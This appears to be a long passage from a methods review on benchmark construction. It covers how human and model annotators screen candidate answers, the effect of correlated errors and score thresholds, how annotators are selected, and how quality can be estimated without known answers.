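People can learn to tell good answers from bad ones if they find out whether their judgements were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for one of two answers. When students saw the correct answer after each discussion, they followed a model that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the model that had always been right 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48% of the time. Workers who screen a benchmark can get such feedback only on planted test questions, if there are any, because the researchers don't have the correct answers to the rest.

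Wrong answers can seem more convincing than correct ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an answer with no explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of incorrect answers and 67.2% of correct ones, and spent less time on the incorrect ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot, and they do not expect the result to hold in general. But benchmark makers often look for hard questions too, and on those questions a wrong answer is most likely to match what workers already believe.

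Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people sensibly lost confidence in an answer when the model said it was unsure, but that longer explanations made them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Palta and colleagues showed people answers to commonsense questions, each with a short argument for it written by GPT-4o. The arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.45 points on a 5-point plausibility scale. They lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.26 points on one benchmark and 0.44 on the other, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. Correct answers still scored higher on average, but their lead shrank from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the first benchmark and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the second.

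Experts can also reward neatness. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) mixed faulty programs by students with faulty programs by Claude Sonnet 4. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which were which, rated how authentic each mistake looked, from 1 to 5. The model's mistakes averaged 4.27 and the students' 3.78, although the students' mistakes were authentic by definition. The model had been told to make exactly one mistake per program, and it mostly produced tidy, textbook ones. Students sometimes made several at once or chose the wrong approach. Because the raters judged authenticity rather than correctness, and each program generally had only one rater, the study doesn't show how often crowd workers accept wrong answers. It does show that raters can score how well something fits a familiar pattern instead of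 the property they were asked to rate.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, that their chosen model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people who saw no advice declined to answer 35% of the questions, while people who automatically saw the model's answer declined 1%. Paying for correct answers and deducting money for wrong ones helped only partly, raising the share of correct answers among people who saw the advice from 7% to 14%. In a similar experiment where advice was optional, access to it raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. These participants were answering questions, not grading answers, and the influence of a displayed answer (anchoring) may differ between the two tasks. But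 if the same thing happens during screening, few workers will choose "not sure" even when they should.

The argument is therefore strong for sums and for facts that workers can look up, provided they actually check, but weak for specialist medical questions judged by lay people. For predictions, it supports only the weaker conclusion that most people would expect the approved answer. For moral dilemmas, it depends on the assumption that there is a correct answer to recognise.

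### When annotators disagree

Many researchers treat disagreement between annotators as noise, so they take a majority vote or drop the disputed items. This is sensible when the disagreement comes from tired or careless workers, since their mistakes tend to cancel out if they are independent. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) accepts that a single truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is.

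Aroyo and Welty (2013) argue in *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard* that "disagreement is not noise but signal". In a later paper, they compare two sentences. One states that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, and every worker marked the same relation. The other mentions that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. Workers disagreed about how this sentence relates antibiotics to typhus, because it only hints at a connection. A majority vote would give both sentences a label and hide the difference between them.

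Aroyo and Welty also distrust agreement that comes from strict instructions. One set of official guidelines used a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital. Annotators had to mark her as located in the capital, although the sentence can easily mean she has left it. Rules like this raise agreement scores without making the labels more accurate.

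In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. But poor medical advice doesn't become safe when most lay people approve of it. Their own method also removes workers who consistently disagree with everyone else, so in practice they treat some disagreement as error.

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, propose that researchers keep annotators' differing judgements and use them when building and testing models, instead of reducing them to a majority vote. They call this approach data perspectivism.

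Plank calls legitimate differences between annotators "human label variation" and separates them from errors such as lapses of attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that only one side can be right. For example, if someone asks "Everything ok?" and hears "I'm just mad at my agent", the reply can defensibly be read as a yes or a no. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) builds this distinction into a statistical model, with one term for what each annotator believes the right label to be and another for how reliably the annotator expresses that belief. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) advises against deciding in advance whether a given difference in labels reflects legitimate variation or error.

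Researchers could ask the same workers again after a few weeks. Workers who change their answers were probably careless or unsure. If they repeat their answers, their views are stable but can still be mistaken, as when someone always names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Researchers therefore still need outside evidence, or an argument about the question itself, to decide whether a minority answer is legitimate.

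### What ValuePrism's annotators agreed on

ValuePrism, a collection of values, rights and duties written by GPT-4, shows that wide agreement can leave a moral question open. All three crowd workers approved 91% of the entries. All three also approved 87% of GPT-4's labels for whether an entry counted for or against the action.

Sorensen and colleagues then surveyed 613 people from varied backgrounds, making a particular effort to reach marginalised groups. The participants gave about 31,000 judgements on 683 entries, covering 100 situations. They said whether they agreed with each entry and whether a perspective was missing. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups.

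This is useful evidence that no large group rejected the collection as a whole, but it doesn't show that the groups hold the same values. Each entry received about 45 judgements on average. Only 34 participants identified as Hispanic or Latino, so a typical entry probably had two or three judgements from them, too few to show whether the group objected to it. All the participants lived in the United States. And people who agree that honesty and a friend's feelings both matter can still disagree about whether to tell the lie.

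The crowd workers who checked the 10% sample suggested missing entries only 0.35% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues take this as a sign of good coverage, but it is weak evidence because omissions are hard to notice. In a better test, they extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found matches in the collection for 97.5% of them. However, that test covers only rights, not values or duties.

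### What one reference answer can mean on a contested question

When a question is contested, a reference answer can record what most members of a particular group chose when asked in a particular way, or an answer they found acceptable. Neither shows that a model with a different answer is wrong.

One solution Plank discusses is to store the full spread of human answers and compare it with the probabilities a model assigns. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. One model gives yes a probability of 99%, and another gives it 40%. Ordinary scoring gives the first model full marks and the second none, because the second narrowly picks the minority answer. Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, is 1.18 for the first model and 0.08 for the second, where 0 is a perfect match. The second model therefore reflects the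 division of opinion much better.

Three workers are too few to measure how much people disagree about an answer. If 60% of people would approve an answer, three workers chosen at random will all approve it about 22% of the time, and it will look as if everyone agrees. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments on medical sentences, the spread of answers became stable only at about 15 workers per sentence.

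Benchmark makers can also change the question to one about what people think. "Should she lie to her friend?" may have no answer that everyone must accept, but "Would most adults in the United States say that she should?" does, and a well-designed survey can find it.

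## What a score threshold lets through and what it removes

Annotators who screen candidate answers sometimes accept a wrong one, which can then become a reference answer, and sometimes reject a correct one, which may cause the benchmark to lose a good question. The score threshold sets the balance between these losses. For questions with one correct answer, simple probability shows where that balance lies.

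### How many wrong answers pass

The share of wrong references depends on how many candidates are correct, how often annotators accept correct candidates, and how often they accept wrong ones (the false acceptance rate).

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidate answers, of which 800 are correct. Three annotators judge every answer, and each accepts a correct answer 95% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time. Their mistakes on any given answer are independent.

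If at least two of the three annotators must accept an answer, all three accept a correct one with probability 0.95³, or 0.857, and exactly two accept it with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 0.135. A correct answer therefore passes with probability 0.993. For a wrong answer, the same calculation gives 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 0.216. About 794 correct answers and 43 wrong ones pass, so 5.2% of the reference answers that pass are wrong.

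If all three must accept an answer, about 686 correct answers pass (800 × 0.857) and only 5 wrong ones (200 × 0.027). This lowers the share of wrong references to 0.8% but removes another 108 correct answers.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let c be the share of candidates that are correct, A the chance that a correct candidate passes the whole filter, and F the chance that a wrong one does. Then:

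share of wrong references = (1 − c)F / [(1 − c)F + cA]

The same annotators and the same threshold can therefore produce very different benchmarks, depending on how good the generator is:

| Candidates that are correct | Wrong references, one annotator | Two of three accept | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 24.0% | 17.9% | 3.1% |

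A generator that is right 80% of the time overall may be right only half the time on the hardest questions, so the bottom row matters even for that generator. Wrong references would then be more than three times as common among those questions as the overall figure suggests. Annotators probably also accept more wrong answers on hard questions, which would make the difference larger.

Lay judges can have a false acceptance rate much higher than the illustrative 30%. In the medical experiment by Shekar and colleagues, lay participants approved 87% of GPT-3's less accurate answers. Even if three such participants judged independently and all had to approve, less accurate answers would make up 38% of those that passed, down from 44% before screening.

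### When annotators make the same mistakes

The figure of 0.8% relies heavily on independence. Real wrong answers vary in how convincing they are, and a convincing one is likely to fool several people. Suppose that a quarter of the 200 wrong answers are convincing, and each annotator accepts these 90% of the time but accepts the other wrong answers only 10% of the time. The average false acceptance rate is still 30%, but unanimity now works much less well:

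| Type of answer | Candidates | Chance that one annotator accepts | Expected number that all three accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 95% | 686 |
| Wrong but convincing | 50 | 90% | 36 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 150 | 10% | Fewer than 1 |

About 5.1% of the reference answers are now wrong, compared with 6.2% under a two-of-three majority, so the stricter rule hardly helps. Researchers would struggle to notice the problem from the retention rate, which is 72% here and 69% when mistakes are independent. The average false acceptance rate wouldn't reveal it either, because it is 30% in both cases.

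Hiring more annotators may not be enough to make screening reliable. In 1785 Condorcet showed that if voters vote independently and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes rival results in which even very large groups remain fallible. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) prove one that closely fits screening.

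In Dietrich and List's model, every juror sees the same evidence, which is sometimes misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Extra jurors can correct only for each other's misreadings of the evidence, so as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Dietrich and List also show that even a unanimous verdict from a huge jury may fail to remove reasonable doubt.

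Annotators who read the same candidate answer are in much the same position. With enough of them, a majority vote would reject all 150 unconvincing wrong answers but accept all 50 convincing ones. Wrong references would then make up 50 out of 850, or 5.9%, only slightly below the 6.2% with three annotators.

Requiring unanimity from a larger group works somewhat better, because annotators in this example accept convincing wrong answers slightly less often than correct ones. With ten annotators, the share of wrong answers among those kept falls to 3.5%, but only 479 of the 800 correct answers pass. If annotators accepted convincing wrong answers as often as correct ones, no number of annotators or threshold could bring that share below 5.9%.

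Studies of language models used as judges show that shared mistakes can have a large effect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models label 1,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI and compared their labels with the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and on 29 of these (9.1%) they agreed on the wrong label. If their mistakes had been independent, the error rate on pairs where all nine agreed would have been about 0.02%. Some of the 29 labels may be defensible, because the sample deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

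Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, where 0 means no relation between their errors and 1 means that they always err together, then:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The correlation between the nine models was 0.391, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

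Other panels show the same pattern. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels shopping data automatically, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more strongly correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), so a new prompt for an existing model added little.

More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that picked the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

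People seem to be more independent than models, but still far from fully independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. By the same formula, three would be worth about 2.3 to 2.6. These figures are probably too high for factual screening, because the estimate treats the same crowd's majority view as correct and so doesn't count mistakes that most people make.

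*Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reviews evidence that people with similar experience draw on largely the same cues when they answer a question, which may explain why they make the same mistakes. They also tend to give the majority answer faster and more confidently, even when nobody has influenced them. Asking annotators how sure they are is therefore unlikely to expose convincing wrong answers.

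A new source of evidence helps more than another person reading the same text. For example, one annotator could redo a calculation while another looks for an independent source. In the jury model, this is like giving each juror separate evidence.

A low average correlation doesn't guarantee a reliable panel, either. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation sometimes fell while majority decisions became less reliable. They recommend checking directly for shared mistakes, using a small set of items with trusted answers.

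### What strict rules cost

Strict rules discard good items as well as bad ones, and they lose more good items with each added judgement. If an item must pass twelve judgements, and a good item passes each one 95% of the time, only 54% of good items (0.95¹²) survive. To keep 90% of them, the pass rate on each judgement would have to be 99.1%. SimpleToM had a rule of this kind, under which any one of twelve answers could remove a story.

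This calculation also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent. If annotators tend to reject the same good items, perhaps because those items look odd at first sight, more good items survive overall, but the ones removed are of one kind.

*SessionIntentBench* (2025) tests how well models understand online shoppers' intentions. Three annotators labelled 14,000 questions for each of four tasks, and the researchers took the majority label as ground truth. The annotators split two to one on 28% of the questions in one task and 66% in another. Requiring a unanimous vote would have removed 44% of all the questions.

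In the task with the most disagreement, all three annotators agreed on only 34.5% of the questions. Three people choosing between two labels at random would all agree 25% of the time. Majority labels are weak evidence in a task like that, even though every question receives one.

There is good reason to send disputed answers to someone better qualified instead of accepting or deleting them all. In the first worked example, where mistakes are independent, two of the three annotators accept about 146 answers and the third objects. About 38 of these answers are wrong. One objection raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 0.8% to 26%, but nearly three-quarters of the disputed answers are still correct.

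### Mean scores, majorities and vetoes

A threshold based on the mean score can hide an objection that a vote would at least record. Suppose five annotators score two answers from 1 to 5:

| Scores | Mean of at least 4 | Most scores are 4 or 5 | All scores are 4 or 5 | No score below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | Passes, with 4.2 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | Fails, with 3.8 | Passes | Fails | Passes |

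The first answer might recommend a drug dose. Four annotators find it clear and complete, but the fifth is a nurse who knows that the dose is ten times too high. The answer still passes on its mean score, while the second answer fails even though nobody seriously objected to it. Averaging makes sense for qualities like clarity, where one reader's high score can offset another's low one. It makes much less sense for correctness, because the dose is dangerous even if most annotators rate the answer highly.

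A majority vote also overrules the nurse. Requiring unanimity removes the answer she objected to, but it also removes an answer over a mild hesitation. The last rule separates the two answers, but it lets one careless annotator veto a good item. Researchers can reduce that risk by asking for a reason with every low score and checking whether the reason is sound.

*Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, a simple majority vote matches the best achievable error rate only if all the workers are equally able. If one specialist is right 95% of the time, two other workers are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right only 82% of the time, which is worse than the specialist alone. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) also notes that adding voters who are much less competent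 can lower a group's accuracy.

Giving more weight to better workers solves this problem if researchers can identify them, usually by testing everyone on questions with known answers. It doesn't correct shared mistakes, because if the specialist finds a wrong answer as convincing as the others do, the answer passes under any weighting.

### How filtering changes the mix of questions

A filter also changes the mix of questions in a benchmark. Suppose every reference answer is correct, and half of the items are easy and half are hard. Each annotator accepts an easy item 99% of the time and a hard item 80% of the time. Requiring all three annotators to accept an item keeps 97% of the easy items and 51% of the hard ones. Hard items therefore fall from half of the total to about a third, which makes the test easier.

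A score threshold also removes contested questions, because people who fully understand them still answer them differently. A benchmark of social judgement may then measure only how well models handle situations that everyone sees the same way. That can be useful, but the benchmark's name and description should make the restriction clear.

*MUCH* (2025), a test for detecting false claims in model output, shows this kind of shift. The researchers kept a text only if two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, agreed on the label of every claim in it. The discarded texts averaged 5.30 claims, compared with 4.26 for those kept. The researchers describe the discarded texts as ambiguous, and agreement between human annotators did rise after filtering, from a kappa of 0.797 to 0.922. But each additional claim also makes it more likely that the two models will disagree somewhere in the text, so the rule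 will remove texts with many claims more often even if each claim is no harder to label.

A benchmark can also exclude everything its annotators find too difficult. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a geometry problem set from which two of the researchers removed anything the human annotators failed to solve. The manual screening kept 56% of the candidate problems. Requiring a human solution is a sensible check that a problem can be solved, but it means the benchmark can't show that a model solves problems its annotators could not.

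Filtering doesn't always remove the unclear cases. *PADMÉ* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, reports a filter that raised agreement on the labels without favouring the pairs that annotators felt surest about. After filtering, their mean confidence was 1.51 on a scale from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). The test covered only 150 pairs, so it could have missed a modest shift towards easier ones.

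*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed record of how filtering changes the mix of items, though its filters remove easy items instead of hard ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted errors into published machine learning papers. A tested model has to find the inserted error, and the reference answer is the set of passages the error affects.

Each of the two models then filtered its own errors. It first checked that each error was valid, then predicted whether another model would find it too easily. Next it tried to find the error itself, and the researchers discarded the errors it found. They also removed papers whose altered files failed to compile, and picked one error at random from each remaining paper. The table shows how the mix of GPT-5's errors changed:

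| Type of error | After the validity check (9,105 errors) | After the prediction of difficulty (1,722) | After the attempt to find them (632) | Final benchmark (265) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 34% | 45% | 36% | 39% |
| Algorithm or proof | 25% | 34% | 34% | 28% |
| Implementation | 24% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Incorrect or incomplete analysis | 12% | 10% | 15% | 16% |
| Reported results | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
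| Other or unknown | 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

Implementation errors, such as a mismatch between the described method and the experiment, fell from 2,186 to 16. Nearly all of those removed were cut because GPT-5 predicted they would be easy to find. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same kind of prediction about its own errors, it kept 179 of 200 implementation errors. Part of this contrast could come from differences in the errors themselves or in how they were labelled, since each model sorted its own errors into types. Even so, the choice of model for this one filtering step probably had a large effect on what the benchmark tests.

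The best model found 39.1% of the errors in the final benchmark when it could suggest up to ten passages. That score applies to this selection of errors, not to errors in scientific papers generally. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of error types shifts and report separate results for the three most common types.

Removing easy items can also increase the share of wrong references. A model can't find an inserted error that isn't an error, so an invalid item looks difficult and survives. If 1% of GPT-5's 9,105 errors had been invalid and all had survived, they would have made up 14% of the 632 that remained. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that annotators agreed less about the remaining items when stronger models did the filtering. The researchers could not tell whether those items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

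The automatic validity check in FLAWS passed more than 99% of the errors from both GPT-5 and Gemini. People accepted a smaller share, judging 57 of 59 GPT-5 errors and 53 of 59 Gemini errors to be valid. The invalid ones mostly restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had, although the validity prompt had asked the models to reject changes that only highlighted an existing weakness.

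Researchers can make such shifts visible by keeping some of what they remove. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes a filter that drops questions all the leading models answer correctly with high confidence. The researchers kept a random 10% of those questions and marked them as easy. Researchers who screen by agreement could likewise release a marked sample of rejected items and exclude them from the main score until someone has settled their answers.

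### Checking the filter with a random sample

Researchers can estimate how many wrong reference answers have passed by having new people check a random sample of accepted items, ideally without showing them the stored answers first.

Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't rule out errors in the rest of the benchmark. If a share p of the references is wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, which is approximately 3/n. For 50 items the limit is 5.8%, so a benchmark with nearly 6% wrong references could still produce a clean sample. It takes about 100 clean items to lower the limit to 3% and about 300 to lower it to 1%.

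Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did an audit of this kind in *MMEnterprise-Bench*. Their benchmark has 1,613 questions about simulated workplace records, such as emails, chat messages and slides. Language models wrote many of the questions and answers and screened them. Three annotators then reviewed 50 items that the automatic filter had accepted and 50 it had rejected, without knowing which were which.

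None of the three reviewers rejected any of the 50 accepted items. This is good evidence that the filter worked fairly well, but the error rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%, which would mean about 94 questions with a serious fault. That limit covers only faults the reviewers could notice. If they would have missed half of the faults, it doubles to about 12%. The reviewers were the researchers themselves, who knew the material well but may have shared its assumptions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain.

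In a sample of 50 rejected items, all three annotators found 21 (42%) acceptable. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be from about 28% to 56%. Some of these items may not have been lost, since the researchers revised some rejected items instead of discarding them. Few benchmark makers check the items they discard, although this takes no more work than checking the ones they keep.

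Outside reviewers provide a more independent test. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions, recruited two outsiders after its researchers had written the reference answers. One saw a true and a false answer to each of 100 random questions and disagreed with the researchers on 7 of them. The other answered 250 questions with access to the internet, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers as false.

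The second check was more demanding because that person had to produce an answer instead of choosing between two. The similar results make the estimate more believable, though either outsider could have been the one who was wrong. For the first check alone, plausible disagreement rates range from about 3% to 14%.

Comparing the references with another model's answers is cheaper than paying reviewers and can flag items for closer review, but it can't replace a human audit. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) points out that if a model and the annotators misunderstand the same kind of item, their answers agree and the error goes undetected.

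A single random sample may also contain too few of the questions most likely to have wrong answers. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions are especially hard, a sample of 50 will include about five of them. Even if those five contain no errors, the error rate among the hard questions could still be as high as 45%. To show that the answers to hard questions are reliable, researchers need to sample those questions separately and in larger numbers.

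## How the annotators are chosen and what selection does

The number of wrong answers that get through a filter depends on who judges them, so researchers try to pick good annotators. Most first use the platform's records to limit who can apply, usually by location, number of past tasks and approval rate (the share of a worker's submissions that earlier clients accepted), and then give applicants a qualification test. Some add a longer trial, and some keep checking workers during the main job and remove those who do badly.

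Wang and Song (2024) used most of these steps for *MARS*. ChatGPT wrote altered versions of events from books and Wikipedia, along with their consequences, and crowd workers judged whether each was plausible. Applicants needed at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. They then answered at least 20 test questions, some easy and some hard, and had to match the researchers' answers on 80%. Those who passed answered harder questions and explained their reasoning, and Wang and Song dismissed anyone who had misunderstood the task. During the main job, they told workers about common mistakes and removed those who did badly. For the benchmark's three tasks, they chose 36 of 481 workers, 24 of 377 and 32 of 409.

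Twenty questions is long for a test of this kind, but people can still pass by luck. If the questions have two possible answers, a guesser will reach 80% about 0.6% of the time, so about three out of 481 guessers would pass. Someone who is right 70% of the time would pass about 24% of the time. Many tests are much shorter. SimpleToM's had five stories, and 19 of 100 applicants passed.

### Twelve workers out of 200

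Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, recruited Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries of articles and recorded what happened at each step. Every applicant was in the United States and had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Applicants studied six qualities of a good summary, such as being faithful to the article and covering its most important points. They then read three articles, each with one summary, and decided whether the summary had each quality. Zhang and colleagues compared these answers with their own. The last article also contained an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, to catch anyone who wasn't reading.

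Of the 200 applicants, 62 failed this attention check despite their near-perfect approval rates. Approval rates are a weak filter partly because clients don't always reject poor work. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had not rejected anyone's work, even that of the 62 who failed.

Eight workers answered everything correctly and 18 made one mistake. These 26 could go on to a trial in which they rated 40 summaries, in ten batches, for how well each covered the important points. Twelve finished. Anyone who completed all ten batches passed, so the trial tested stamina more than accuracy. It paid about $7.50 an hour, so some who dropped out may have found better-paid work. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 per selected worker.

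One of the 12 workers had submitted most batches in less time than it takes to read the article. This worker had made only one mistake on the test and had finished the trial, so neither step screened them out. Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem because the worker's ratings differed from everyone else's. Krippendorff's alpha for the group was 0.396 with this worker and 0.454 without. Three researchers who did the same trial reached an alpha of only 0.201.

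In the main job, workers compared two short summaries and rated, from 1 to 5, how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. Eight of the 12 finished all 30 batches within a week, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.534. Zhang and colleagues gave the same job to 276 workers who met the platform filters but had taken no test. Their alpha was 0.080, so selection greatly increased agreement among the workers.

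### Consistent workers can still be wrong

Zhang and colleagues then picked 50 questions at random and compared the workers' median ratings with those of a group of experts. They used Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The selected workers scored 0.03. Eight workers from CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers find reliable annotators, scored 0.08. GPT-4 scored 0.83.

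In one question, the first summary was about a chief executive who rarely speaks to the press, and the second read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." The experts gave the overlap between them a 1, the lowest score, but the median rating was 5, the highest, among both the selected workers and the CloudResearch workers. The two groups' ratings also correlated with each other, although Zhang and colleagues had recruited the groups separately. Both groups seem to have shared a way of scoring that differed from the experts'.

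The 95% confidence interval for the selected workers' coefficient is −0.61 to 0.65, which Zhang and colleagues consider too wide to support any conclusion. They may be too cautious, because the usual formula for 50 independent questions gives an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31, which would rule out close agreement with the experts. However, the questions came from only 30 batches, so they were not fully independent. The experts agreed only moderately with one another (alpha = 0.52), but their ratings can't have been mostly noise if GPT-4 matched them so well.

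The qualification test may partly explain this, because it covered different skills from the main job. Workers qualified by judging a summary against an article, but the job was to compare the information in two summaries.

Disagreement between workers is better evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If two workers disagree about a yes-or-no question with one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so two workers who disagree on 30% of such questions have an average error rate of at least 15%. Agreement doesn't set a maximum error rate, because workers can make the same mistakes. If all eight workers had read the rating scale backwards, their alpha could have been 1 while their correlation with the experts was −1.

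### Checking the work of selected annotators

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) reviewed individual decisions by workers who had passed a test. The workers read short texts, such as weather forecasts and football reports, that language models had written from data. They marked each passage that contained an error and chose one of six categories for it, such as "contradictory" or "misleading". To qualify, they had to get an F1 score above 0.5 on five texts, where 1 means that their marks match the researchers' exactly. When seven of the researchers annotated the same 12 texts, their average agreement with each other was 0.444. The pass mark was therefore higher than the researchers' average agreement, although the five texts they picked for the test may have been clearer than the rest.

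Kasner and colleagues checked a sample of 108 annotations by these workers and judged 49 (45.3%) to be correct. Another 4 were partly correct, 17 had the wrong category, 31 were incorrect and 7 were impossible to decide. Screening a candidate answer is easier than this task, since the worker doesn't have to mark the exact passage or name the type of error. A fairer comparison is the share of annotations that marked at least a partly real problem, which was about 65%.

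Only one researcher reviewed each annotation, and the researchers' modest agreement suggests that a second reviewer might have judged some of them differently. The review also covered only the errors that workers had marked, so it can't show how many they missed, the number that matters most for screening.

The selected workers in MARS did much better. Three postgraduates with experience in language processing checked samples from its three tasks and agreed with 94.0%, 96.5% and 93.5% of the labels. Each label was the majority vote of five workers, which would have corrected many individual mistakes. The workers also only had to judge whether something was plausible, and most people's opinion on that is close to the truth.

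In *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) needed workers to find errors in explanations written by language models. Four workers remained after two rounds of testing, with one example in each. The paper reports a kappa of 0.69 between these workers and one of the researchers. But the selection was designed to produce good agreement with a researcher, because it excluded everyone whose test answers did not closely match the researchers' answers.

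| Study | Test | Workers selected | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three summaries, then a trial with 40 ratings | 12 of 200 (6%) | Correlation of 0.03 with experts, with a wide interval |
| Wang and Song | At least 20 questions | 36 of 481, 24 of 377 and 32 of 409 (about 7%) | Postgraduates agreed with 93.5% to 96.5% of labels |
| Kasner and colleagues | Five texts | 50 of 230 (22%) | 45.3% of sampled annotations correct |
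| Kim and colleagues | Two explanations | 4 | Kappa of 0.69 with one of the researchers |

A test can reject 94% of applicants because it is demanding or because it is ambiguous, so a low pass rate doesn't prove that the selected workers are good.

### Estimating quality without known answers

A qualification test covers only a few items. To judge workers on the rest, researchers can estimate each worker's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and disagreement. In the classic method, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, the correct answers and the workers' error rates are both unknown, and each helps to estimate the other. Applied to screening, it can work like this:

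1. Take the majority vote on each candidate as its provisional status, correct or wrong.
2. For each worker, calculate how often they accept candidates that count as correct and how often they accept candidates that count as wrong.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each candidate is correct, so that more reliable workers have more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

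Suppose that 80% of candidates count as correct and step 2 gives these rates:

| Worker | Accepts correct candidates | Accepts wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 60% |

A rejects a candidate that B and C accept. The chance of this pattern is 0.032 (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8) if the candidate is correct and 0.324 (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) if it is wrong. Multiplying these by the shares of correct and wrong candidates (0.8 and 0.2) gives 0.0256 and 0.0648, so the candidate has a 28% chance of being correct. A majority vote would accept it, but this method gives A's objection more weight.

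MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses a simpler model of how workers label. It assumes that for each item, a worker either gives the right label or picks one without regard to the item, for example by always choosing "yes". A worker's competence score is MACE's estimate of how often they do the former. Researchers can then weight votes by competence or drop everyone below a cut-off.

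*Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* extends this approach to short written answers. The method starts with a vote among the workers' answers and then repeatedly adjusts the weight of each worker's vote. It requires every question to have a single correct answer, so it is unsuitable for most moral dilemmas and many predictions about people.

These methods also depend on workers making their mistakes independently. If most workers make the same mistake, the methods count it as correct and give a lower score to anyone who avoided it.

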